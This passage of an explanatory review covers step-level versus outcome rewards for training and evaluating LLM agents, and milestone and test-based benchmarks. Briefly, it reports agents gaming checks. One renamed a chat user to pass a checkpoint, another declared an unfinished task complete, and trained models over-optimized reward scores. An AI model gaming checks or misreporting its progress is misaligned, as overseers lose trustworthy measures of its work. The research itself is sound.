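A password with 20 positions and two options for each illustrates the difficulty. The outcome is 1 only if all 20 positions are right. If the old policy guesses at random, almost every log records a failure, which shows only that at least one of the 20 guesses was wrong. By the paper's formula, a learner needs more than 260,000 runs before its expected shortfall can fall below 1/8. If the log marked each position as right or wrong, a single run would reveal the password.

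This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' result, because the password task can't satisfy both of its assumptions, that the outcome is a sum of step rewards and that coverage is low. Giving the whole reward at the last step makes the outcome a sum, but the reward then depends on all 20 guesses, so the state has to include them, and coverage rises to about a million.

Whether learning from outcomes takes exponentially many runs depends on how bad the old policy is. With 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, 37% of runs succeed, and each failed run usually contains only one or two mistakes, so outcomes are quite informative. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much information about the steps remains when they are combined into an outcome, and prove that learning takes a polynomial number of runs when both coefficients are moderate.

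Exponential gaps can also arise in short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that can collect new runs. They prove that totals are almost as good as step rewards if a single dataset could cover every policy reasonably well. They also construct a two-step task in which the rewards depend on d features. A learner with step rewards can succeed with about d²/ε² runs, but a learner with only totals needs a number exponential in d. With only totals, the learner faces a search problem in which the reward stays flat until the learner is already close to the answer.

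Training on gradually longer tasks can also avoid the exponential growth in data, without labeling steps. *h1* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which a long task is a chain of skills. In this model, training on full-length tasks with outcome rewards needs batches that grow exponentially with length, because hardly any attempt succeeds at first, whereas starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them does as well as training with a reward at every step. The method requires short versions of the task that a program can check. These are easy to make by chaining arithmetic problems but harder to find for tasks like designing an aircraft.

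Step labels can also mislead when every step has to be right. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that 99% accuracy over 100 steps gives an average of 99 correct steps but only a 37% chance that all are correct. A policy that makes exactly one mistake in every run averages 99 correct steps and never succeeds, while a policy that is perfect in half its runs and wrong at every step in the other half averages only 50 but succeeds half the time.

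### Early steps whose effects fade

Emadi also argues that outcomes carry almost no information about steps far from the end. The argument uses a number η between 0 and 1, the share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. Let Δ² measure the initial difference. To tell from outcomes alone whether step t was good or bad, with a total error rate of at most ε, takes at least

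n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(T−t) · Δ²)

runs. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million runs, outcomes can say something about steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32 steps. Running many attempts in parallel from the same point helps little if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most 10 independent ones.

Emadi says that this setting falls outside the equivalence theorem because coverage grows exponentially with the length of the task. A more basic difference is that the two papers have different goals. Suppose a project is in either good or bad condition, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, so that η is 0.81. A mistake 50 steps before the end changes the chance of finishing in good condition by 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point. Detecting an effect this small takes tens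 of thousands of runs, and that number grows tenfold with every 11 additional steps. But a developer who cares only about the final outcome loses very little by missing the mistake. Jia and colleagues look for a policy with a nearly optimal outcome, and such a policy may contain early mistakes that hardly affect the outcome.

Finding the mistake matters more if someone needs to know which step was wrong, or if the continuation policy will change. The formula holds the later steps fixed, but if the agent learned to build on its early work instead of overwriting it, the same early mistake would do much more harm. For people who need to judge every step, Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks are best when each step blurs the signal equally, and that the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to task length.

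The papers do conflict over how to interpret failures in practice. Models that learn to predict success from outcomes often give nearly the same prediction for every early step. Emadi considers this the best possible prediction from the available information, given the paper's assumptions, whereas Jia and colleagues would look for a fault in the algorithm. Measuring how quickly the effects of steps fade in real agents would help decide between these explanations. If runs restarted from different early steps have very different success rates, those steps contained information that the model could have learned.

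### Learning to judge steps from final verdicts

Labels can also be used to train a verifier rather than the agent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proves that for a chain of n steps, outcome labels require more examples than step labels by a factor on the order of n/log n. For 100 steps, that factor is about 20, ignoring constants. The result assumes that the steps are not redundant, and the gap is much smaller than the exponential gaps above.

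Experiments suggest that verifiers can learn some step-level skill without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded language models only for correct final verdicts, then tested whether they could find the first wrong step. On agent tasks, the three models' average accuracy rose by 5.4, 4.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. To judge a final answer in mathematics, a model usually has to check each line of the derivation. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no single wrong step to find.

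## Training search and web agents with step rewards

Most of a web agent's actions can't be marked right or wrong the way a line of algebra can. To post a comment, an agent may first have to leave the page and log in. If it clicks the wrong button, it can often go back. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) use examples like these in *AgentPRM* to argue that a step score should measure how much closer an action brings the agent to its goal.

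Researchers estimate this in several ways, and nearly all of them report that the scores help. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because some experiments include no comparison with training on outcomes alone, and most don't count all the computation the scores require.

Many of the experiments use simulated tasks. ALFWorld is a text game with household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy a suitable product. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of hard research questions that take many searches of a fixed collection of documents.

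### Counting how earlier runs ended

The most direct estimate of an action's value is how often runs succeed after it. Math-Shepherd measured this by restarting a solution from each step. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, by Sanjiban Choudhury, avoids restarts. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and a program collects all the runs that took the same action a after the same history h. If G(h, a) is that set of runs, the label for the action is

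Q̂(h, a) = average over runs in G(h, a) of γ^(steps left) × R

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the discount γ, which is at most 1, favors quicker success.

Suppose the agent attempts the mug task eight times. Five runs begin at the shelf and three of them succeed, so without a discount that action gets a label of 0.6. Three begin at the cabinet and one succeeds, so that action gets 0.33. Later in the task, few runs share the same history. An action that only one run took gets that run's outcome as its label, which is no more informative than outcome supervision. A reward model trained on all the labels can make up for some of this, because it also learns from similar situations in other runs.

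The agent then trains to maximize

E[ Q_φ(h, a) ] − β KL(new policy ‖ previous policy)

where Q_φ is the reward model's prediction and KL measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. After that, the agent collects new runs and the cycle repeats.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1% over three training cycles of 10,000 runs each. It reached 91.0% when the final agent generated 16 responses at each turn and used the one with the highest score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reached 76.1% with the same prompt and no training on the game. These comparisons don't control for training or computation. The baselines are the agent before these cycles and models that weren't trained on the game, so the results don't separate the effect of step scores from that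 of 30,000 training runs.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train a reward model to predict both an action's Q-value, which they call its promise, and the change from the step before, which they call progress. If Mₜ is the model's prediction for step t and Q̂ₜ is the label, the model minimizes

½ (Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β [ (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁) ]²

When every action has a predictable effect and the only reward comes at the end, the change in Q-value from one step to the next equals the action's advantage.

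To see what the progress term adds, suppose the correct values for two consecutive steps are 0.40 and 0.55. One model predicts 0.50 and 0.65, and another predicts 0.50 and 0.45. Every prediction is off by 0.10, so the promise term is the same for both models. The progress term penalizes only the second model, because the first correctly predicts an improvement of 0.15 while the second predicts a drop of 0.05 after a helpful action.

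The labels come from single runs, with no restarts. Each label combines the model's earlier prediction with the changes that followed it:

δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, which is zero until the end. The last step's label is the actual outcome. A λ near 0 makes a label depend mostly on the model's next prediction, while a λ near 1 gives more weight to what happened later in the run. Labeling a ten-step run with eight restarts per step would take 80 more partial runs.

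Xi and colleagues tested the model mainly as a guide for search. In the widest version, a program keeps eight unfinished runs, tries eight actions from each and retains the eight that score highest. The table gives results for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world where an agent follows instructions) and TextCraft (a text game about crafting items).

| Score that guides the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
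|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Promise and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Every row used the same search width, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Xi and colleagues also report that their model needs less than an eighth of the computation at test time to match the alternatives. However, these gains come from selecting actions, which tests a score less severely than training does. Even then, a poor score can make results worse. With a 0.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, widening the search from two runs and two actions to eight and eight lowered the result from 19.5 to 8.0 when an outcome reward model guided it, but raised it from 30.5 to 62.5 when promise and progress were used.

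Choudhury considers this kind of search impractical for agents in general, because nobody can list in advance the situations an action might lead to. Xi and colleagues assume that each action has a single fixed effect. That assumption can hold in a simulator, but not on a live website where the agent has just placed an order.

### Rewards from ranked runs

A developer who can't score single actions may still be able to say which of two whole runs went better. A model can learn step rewards from such rankings. The developer trains a copy of the agent, π_φ, and compares its action probabilities with those of a fixed reference model, π_ref:

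r(h, a) = β log[ π_φ(a | h) / π_ref(a | h) ]

Training adjusts the copy so that the better run in each pair gets the higher total reward. If D is the difference between the totals of runs 1 and 2, the model's probability that run 1 is better is

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

With β = 1, an action twice as likely under the copy as under the reference model gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and an action half as likely gets a reward of about −0.69.

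The rankings constrain only the total rewards, so step rewards must again be inferred from whole runs, using comparisons instead of numerical scores. This is feasible when the runs overlap enough to show which actions made the difference. On the web, luck can also distort the inferred rewards. If a search engine happens to return a useful page in one run, the query may get credit even if it would usually have failed.

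*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a related method that compares decisions made under similar conditions and uses final outcomes to judge which was better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, removing these comparisons from the training objective lowered success by 1.41 points on WebShop and 0.78 on ALFWorld. Each figure comes from one training run per version, so chance could explain differences this small.

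Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the log-ratio formula on mathematics in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, taking the ratio from the model in training instead of a copy that had learned from rankings. They isolated the part of each reward's training update that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce, and measured how well it agreed with the direction that raises accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A reward from repeated continuations averaged 0.84. The log-ratio reward averaged −0.01, the same as the continuation reward after it was shuffled among the steps of each solution. The formula alone therefore doesn't make a step reward informative, though a copy that has learned from ranked runs might do better.

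### Watching the answer become predictable

Search questions often have a short answer that the developer knows during training. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use it to score each search or page visit by how much easier the answer becomes to predict. They keep a frozen copy of the agent from before training. After each tool call k, the copy reads the transcript so far and gives the average log-probability, ℓₖ, of each token in the correct answer. The remaining gap and the credit for the next call are

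dₖ = −ℓₖ + ε

δₖ = log( dₖ / dₖ₊₁ )

where ε is a small positive constant. A call that halves the gap earns 0.69, a useless one earns about zero, and one that makes the correct answer less likely gets a negative score. Over a whole run, the credits add up to log(d₀ / d_T), so the agent can't raise the total by repeating searches that find nothing new. This is potential-based shaping, with the frozen copy supplying the potential.

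The ratio gives more credit for the same gain when the agent is closer to the answer. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, one call raises the average log-probability from −5.12 to −1.57 and another from −10.66 to −7.11. Both gain about 3.55, but the first earns a credit of 1.18 and the second 0.41, because the first closes a much larger share of the remaining gap to zero.

The method can assign a large amount of credit or blame to a single action. In another run, an agent had to find the earlier name of a software company. After five tool calls with little progress, it searched for the company's name change and found that Errplane had become InfluxData. That search received 5.44 of the run's total credit of about 6.6. In a failed run, an agent had to count the women with a particular surname and had already gathered enough evidence for the correct answer, two. It then searched an incomplete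 page for the name "Bush", found no match and eventually answered zero. The method assigned that search a credit of −4.05.

A search may return only links, so the agent doesn't see the evidence until it opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average each call's credit with those of the next two calls, weighted 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. For example, if a search has a credit of 0, the page visit after it has 2 and the next call has 0, the search's average is 0.8 × 2 / 2.44 = 0.66. They add 0.2 times this average to the usual outcome credit, and give calls near the end of a run an extra share of the outcome. Because of the averaging, the credits no longer depend only on where a run starts and ends.

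The headline result is that Qwen3-4B rose from 7.2% to 35.6% on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of that improvement doesn't require step rewards:

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Outcome rewards only (GRPO) | 30.0 | 36.4 |
| Outcome rewards only (GSPO, a variant) | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| Outcome and step rewards (TRACE) | 35.6 | 42.6 |

For the smaller model, outcome rewards account for 22.8 of the 28.4 points and step rewards add 5.6. For the larger model, TRACE beat the better outcome-only method by only 2.9 points. TRACE also beat GRPO on three open-web benchmarks with both models.

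The methods used the same training questions, browser tools, final reward and procedure for generating runs. Tao and colleagues don't report matching total computation, and TRACE needs extra computation to run the frozen copy over every transcript. Spreading credit over too many later calls lowered TRACE's score to 28.9, slightly below GRPO, and giving the step rewards too much weight lowered it to 31.1. Tao and colleagues compared these settings on BrowseComp-Plus itself, with one training run per setting, so part of the 5.6-point gain may come from picking the setting that scored best.

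The frozen copy measures whether an answer is predictable, not whether the evidence for it is good, so an agent that guesses the right name in a search query could earn credit before finding anything to support it. Tao and colleagues also doubt that the method would work for long outputs such as code changes across several files, where many different answers may be correct.

Absolute scores in this field become outdated quickly. On BrowseComp, an open-web benchmark, TRACE's smaller agent, with 4 billion parameters, answered 6.7% of the questions. *ABSeeker*, an agent of the same size also trained with step-level credit, reached 37.3%. It started from a newer model, so we can't tell from the gap which reward is better.

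### What the scores cost

Singh and colleagues show how much the accounting can matter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, with and without a reward from repeated continuations. The comparison came out differently depending on what they held equal:

| Held equal | Step rewards compared with outcome rewards |
|---|---|
| Number of training updates | 1.5 points better |
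| Training time on the same hardware | 7.8 points worse |
| Tokens generated | 14.3 points worse |

Four continuations from each of five points in a solution took up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, training with step rewards made 50 updates, compared with 584 for training with outcomes alone. The gap is smaller in training time because a computer can generate continuations in large batches, and the model doesn't train on them. Cutting the continuations from four to one per point reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. Training mainly on problems that the model had about an even chance of solving required less extra compute and worked better, raising accuracy by 0.8 points over ordinary GRPO at equal tokens.

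These were small models solving mathematics problems. An agent's continuations would also have to repeat tool calls, which could take even more resources. But step scores may add more when the agent otherwise gets only a sparse reward at the end of a long task. TRACE and Choudhury's method avoid using most of these resources because neither restarts runs from intermediate steps.

### Redistributing outcome credit

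A step reward that training adds to the outcome reward can pull the agent in a different direction. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, argue that step information should instead decide how to divide up the credit that the outcome has already determined. Their method, TASPO, multiplies a run's outcome credit A by a weight for each turn:

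credit for turn t = wₜ × A

The weights average 1 over the run and stay between 0.6 and 1.4, so every action's credit has the same sign as the run's outcome credit.

To set the weights, a separate language model reads successful attempts at the same task and writes short guidance, such as a condition that the agent must meet before a certain action will work. It then checks which advice applies to the run in question. The agent's own model calculates how likely each action was with and without this guidance. Let dₜ be the average change in log-probability per token of the action, minus the average for the run. Then

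qₜ = tanh( sign(A) × dₜ / 0.5 )

wₜ = 1 + 0.2 (qₜ − average q)

The function tanh keeps qₜ between −1 and 1. The sign of A is there because a larger weight in a failed run means a larger penalty. For a run with three actions, the formula gives:

| dₜ | Credit if the run succeeds (A = 1) | Credit if it fails (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.15 | −0.85 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | −1.15 |

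Yang and colleagues compared TASPO with GRPO on ALFWorld, WebShop and Search-QA (seven question-answering datasets). Each cell gives the percentage of successes or correct answers, first with GRPO and then with TASPO.

| Model | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2 → 86.3 | 36.4 → 43.4 | 63.3 → 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 → 90.0 | 48.6 → 49.8 | 75.0 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 → 66.5 | 44.3 → 46.7 | 43.0 → 64.8 |

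They report an average gain of 10.6 points, using WebShop's partial-credit score instead of its success rate. Both methods had the same number of environment interactions and training updates, but that comparison doesn't count the model that writes the guidance or the extra passes that score actions. The 3B model's 7-point gain on Search-QA is also less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from one dataset, Bamboogle, where the model scored higher before any training (59.7%) than after TASPO (55.2%).

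The experiment closest to the paper's main argument used the 3B model on ALFWorld. GRPO alone reached 75.0% success. Adding a separate objective, which trained the agent to act without a hint as it would have acted with one, raised this to 81.7%. TASPO reached 87.9%. Some of the difference between the last two may come from better hints, because replacing TASPO's guidance with generic advice about the task lowered its success from 86.3% to 76.9%. The paper is still a draft. It describes the sources of its main results as "pending final-run verification" and reports two figures for TASPO on this benchmark, 86.3% and 87.9%.

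Other experiments lend the argument some support. When *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* labeled its comparisons by signs of progress instead of final outcomes, success fell by 1.41 points on WebShop and 3.13 on ALFWorld. A version that added rewards for progress and penalties for setbacks scored 8.28 and 2.66 points below the full method, respectively, though it also differed in other ways. *Self-Credit* (2026) takes an approach similar to TASPO's. During a run, the agent writes summaries that cite its most important turns, and training strengthens the outcome credit for those turns. It outperformed the strongest reinforcement learning baselines on search and research tasks.

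Because TASPO keeps the outcome's sign, it penalizes every action in a failed run, including a search that found the right document. TRACE can reward that search. Suppose one of eight runs succeeds. With the scaling that both methods use, each failed run has an outcome credit of −0.38. If a search in the middle of a failed run earns a step credit of 5.4 and the next two calls change nothing, TRACE adds 0.2 × 5.4 / 2.44 = 0.44 to the search's credit, making it slightly positive. Under TASPO, the search would keep at least 60% of the original penalty.

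If all eight runs fail, the outcome credit is zero and TASPO has nothing to redistribute. This can be the norm early on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled runs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task, no run succeeded. Yet human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs showed some useful sign, such as being valid or making measurable progress.

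Zhang and colleagues therefore score actions against a checklist that a language model writes before training. An action earns credit for revealing relevant evidence or completing part of the task, and loses credit if the environment can't execute it. They report gains over the comparison methods on all three groups of tasks. One part of the reward can credit the same checklist item repeatedly, which gives the agent an incentive to repeat easy actions, while another part credits an item only the first time it is met.

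### A test that needs no training

All of these papers judge a step reward mainly by how well an agent performs when using it. This takes a lot of compute when it involves training, and a worse reward can produce the better agent just because that agent was trained with a better learning rate. Methods that need different training setups are also hard to compare. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the step rewards directly.

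QVal takes a situation, the actions available in it and a strong reference policy, which serves as the continuation policy. A step score is *Q-aligned* if it puts the actions in the same order as their Q-values under that policy:

score(h, a) > score(h, b) whenever Q_ref(h, a) > Q_ref(h, b)

In this invented example, an agent is partway through a research question:

| Action | Q-value | Score from method 1 | Score from method 2 |
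|---|---|---|---|
| Open the official report | 0.70 | 9 | 6 |
| Search again | 0.50 | 8 | 7 |
| Answer now | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |

Method 1 orders all three pairs of actions correctly, although its numbers aren't probabilities. Method 2 orders two correctly. Neither method requires training an agent first, so a researcher can easily compare them on the same situations.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models to produce the scores. The methods included measures of a model's own confidence, self-distillation and the similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Across more than 1,200 experiments, simple prompting consistently did better than recently published methods, and methods from the same family tended to perform alike. These findings held across environments,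 model sizes and ways of presenting the agent's observations. *SignalBench*, apparently an earlier version, reports the same counts and main finding, and describes the measure as a correlation with the reference policy's values.

A developer can therefore start by asking a capable model how good an action is, and adopt a more complicated method only if it ranks actions better or costs less. TRACE and TASPO came out after QVal, so its results don't show how they would rank. They also use the correct answer or successful attempts at the same task, which a prompted model might not have.

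### The reference policy may be the wrong judge

A Q-value depends on who finishes the task. Suppose an agent can open a long technical report or a short summary, with these invented chances of eventual success:

| | Strong reference policy finishes | Agent in training finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Open the report | 80% | 20% |
| Open the summary | 60% | 50% |

QVal would favor a score that ranks the report higher. Training on that score would make the agent worse for now, because it can't yet use what the report contains. If further training taught it to read such reports well, the ranking would turn out to be right. In the ADHD trial, which first treatment looked better also depended on what came next.

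*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) reports a milder mismatch. Its Q-value model learned from the runs of one small agent, Phi-3-mini. Using the model's scores to choose actions doubled that agent's performance on WebShop. The scores also helped other agents, but less, because those agents reached situations and proposed actions unlike those in the data. Choudhury keeps each new policy close to the previous one for a similar reason. Researchers could run QVal's test with the agent in training as the reference policy, but they would have to repeat it as the agent changed.

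### When a well-ranked score fails in training

A score can pass QVal's test perfectly and still be a bad reward. The reference policy's own Q-values are Q-aligned by definition, but the wrong route can have the higher total when Q-values are added up along a run. Exact advantages don't have this problem. The test also covers only the actions that researchers include in it, and training may lead the agent to other actions that the score rates too highly.

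Choudhury's step score lost its value in this way. After 400 training steps, it kept rising while success on ALFWorld fell from 82% to 70%. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when something went wrong, but all their scores kept rising too. Choudhury could detect the failure only by measuring final success.

Singh and colleagues found a more puzzling failure when they gave the continuation reward a large weight. Every four updates, they checked whether the reward still pointed towards higher accuracy. Agreement stayed above 0.96 throughout, but the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. With a small weight, the same reward did about as well as outcomes alone. They suspect that the large weight made the model over-optimize the reward, since its behavior moved about 30 times further from the starting model than with a small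 weight. If so, monitoring a score's quality during training might not reveal the problem either.

Their tests measure the direction of a training update, while QVal's measure the order of actions, and the subject was again mathematics. But they are the closest available check on whether a test that takes little compute predicts the result of training. A version that also accounted for noise and token use ranked the continuation rewards correctly, but it overestimated the accuracy each would reach by one to two points, as much as the gains it was supposed to detect. A developer can use such tests to discard weak candidates, but must still train with both the best candidate and outcome rewards, on the same budget, to find out which works better.

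## Measuring agents by milestones and automated tests

Many developers score intermediate results only to compare finished agents, not to train them. The agents then can't learn to exploit the scores, but the scores can still be misleading. An agent may get through most of a task without finishing it, or write code that passes every test but that the project's maintainers would reject.

### Dividing a task into points

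*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) simulates a software company and gives agents 175 office tasks. The agent uses the company's code, files, project tracker and chat, where language models play its colleagues. Each task is split into checkpoints, which are worth points according to their importance. One task is to get a database server running, and its checkpoints are downloading the code, building the program and starting the server. A short program usually checks each one by inspecting files, websites or the agent's history. A language model grades work that is too varied for a program to check.

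The score for a task reserves half of the credit for finishing:

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. If the three database checkpoints were worth one point each, an agent that built the program but never started the server would score 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33.

The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. By the formula, this means it earned 48% of the points on an average task, and about 26% on the tasks it didn't finish.

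The decision to give half the credit for completion can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A finishes 30% of tasks and earns no points on the rest, while agent B finishes 10% and earns half the points on the rest. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.325, although A finishes three times as many tasks. B ranks first whenever points count for more than about 44% of the score.

Some benchmarks also have a condition that cancels all credit:

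S = G × (points earned / points available)

G is 1 if the work meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that gives zero if a required file is missing or unreadable. The condition can also forbid certain actions, as in the tool-use benchmark ToolSandbox. An agent that correctly updates nine of ten customer records and deletes the tenth would score 0.9 on points alone, but zero under a rule against deleting records.

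Such rules matter because an agent can pass a checkpoint in a way its designer did not anticipate. Xu and colleagues saw an agent fail to find the right person in the company chat and then give another user that person's name. If a checkpoint required only a message to a user with that name, messaging the renamed user would pass it.

### Equal progress, unequal completion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far models get through attacks on simulated computer networks. One exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Suppose one agent completes all 32 steps in half of its runs and stops at step 12 in the others, while a second agent stops at step 22 every time. Both average 22 steps, but only the first ever completes the exercise.

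Real averages can hide a similar split. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from the three runs it completed.

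To predict completion from an average, one has to assume something about how hard the steps are. If an agent has the same chance q of getting past each step, then

completion rate = q³²

average steps = q + q² + … + q³²

Under this assumption, an average of 16 steps implies that 21% of runs finish, and an average of 22 implies 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three. Ten runs are too few to reject the assumption, but both models finished fewer runs than it implies, as one would expect if a few hard steps stop many runs.

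As models improved, step counts provided some warning that completion was coming, but not of how soon. Opus 4.6 was getting halfway before any model had finished, and a model released about two months later finished three times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished 6 of 10 runs.

One model's fast early progress did not predict how far it would get. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled, and overall got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that the step counts can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

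A low milestone count can also be a poor measure of how well an agent handles the most important part of a task. AISI built a second exercise, Cooling Tower, around industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its result didn't show how well it could handle the industrial ones. The newer version finished the exercise in 3 of 10 runs.

### What partial credit gains and loses

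Partial credit is most useful when almost every run fails. On the hardest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, agents fully succeed less than 1% of the time on average. If an agent finishes none of ten runs, its true completion rate could still be as high as 26%, and a developer can't tell it apart from another agent that also finished none. The improvement from 3 to 6 completed runs on The Last Ones isn't statistically clear either, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

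More checkpoints give more information per run, but less than their number suggests, because an agent that passes one checkpoint is more likely to pass the others. If K equally important checkpoints all have the same pass rate and a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks that Snorkel AI also describes, has about 27 checkpoints per task. With an invented correlation of 0.3, these would be worth about three. The best agent there completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so a developer can see a good deal of work that pass/fail scoring would ignore.

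The added precision doesn't help if the points reward the wrong things. An agent can collect many easy points and still fail at the step that makes the work useful. In TheAgentCompany, one agent correctly asked a colleague whom to meet next and got a name. This was progress only if the agent used the answer, but it declared the task finished without contacting that person.

When a task has several good routes, a fixed list of steps penalizes an agent for skipping a step it didn't need. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) handles this by checking the work after the agent finishes and accepting checkpoints in any order. On some tasks, a correct final file also earns the credit for earlier steps, such as reading the inputs, even if the log doesn't show them. OSWorld 2.0 likewise checks the final state of the computer, and its designers looked for valid solutions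 that the checkpoints would reject.

Sometimes nobody knows the route through a network in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Designers could still reward a model for reaching particular parts of such a network, but they couldn't plan a sequence of steps like the one in The Last Ones.

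### Three kinds of agreement

To validate an intermediate measure for comparing agents, researchers would need to check it against the final outcome in three ways:

- *Across tasks.* When the same agent scores higher on one task than on another, it should be more likely to succeed there.
- *Across agents.* Agents with higher average scores should succeed more often.
- *In the size of improvements.* A given gain in the score should go with a predictable gain in success. Medical researchers ask the same of a surrogate when they compare treatment effects across trials.

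The published averages from TheAgentCompany allow a rough check of the last two. Among the seven best setups using closed models, the share of points earned and the share of tasks completed give the same order, partly because a completed task earns all its points. The top three setups completed 30%, 26% and 24% of the tasks, but on the tasks they didn't finish, they earned about 26%, 27% and 27% of the points. Because they failed on different tasks, these figures can't show which one makes better partial progress.

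The sizes of the improvements agree less well. From the fourth-best setup to the third-best, the share of points rises by 18 percentage points and completion by 13. From the third-best to the best, the share of points rises by 3.5 percentage points and completion by 6.3. The gain in completion is 0.7 times the gain in the share of points in the first comparison and 1.8 times in the second.

Xu and colleagues count a task as complete when the agent passes every checkpoint, so their results can't show whether an employer would accept the work. Testing that requires judging the work separately from the score.

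### Code that passes the tests

Software projects offer such a judgment when their maintainers decide whether to merge a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that might fix a bug or add a feature. Many coding benchmarks use automated tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent a real request from an open-source project and checks its solution with tests written by the programmer who originally solved the problem. Tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they may not check everything that maintainers care about.

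METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has compared the two standards twice. In *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

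METR's researchers then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. They found these problems:

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
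| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The tests were informative about whether the code worked, but about little else. In one case, the agent's text-slicing function behaved identically to the human version, but the submission lacked adequate tests and documentation and duplicated what existing code already did. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. Runs that passed the tests needed 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with about 48 minutes for the others, a figure implied by the average for all 15 runs. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample.

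### What maintainers would have merged

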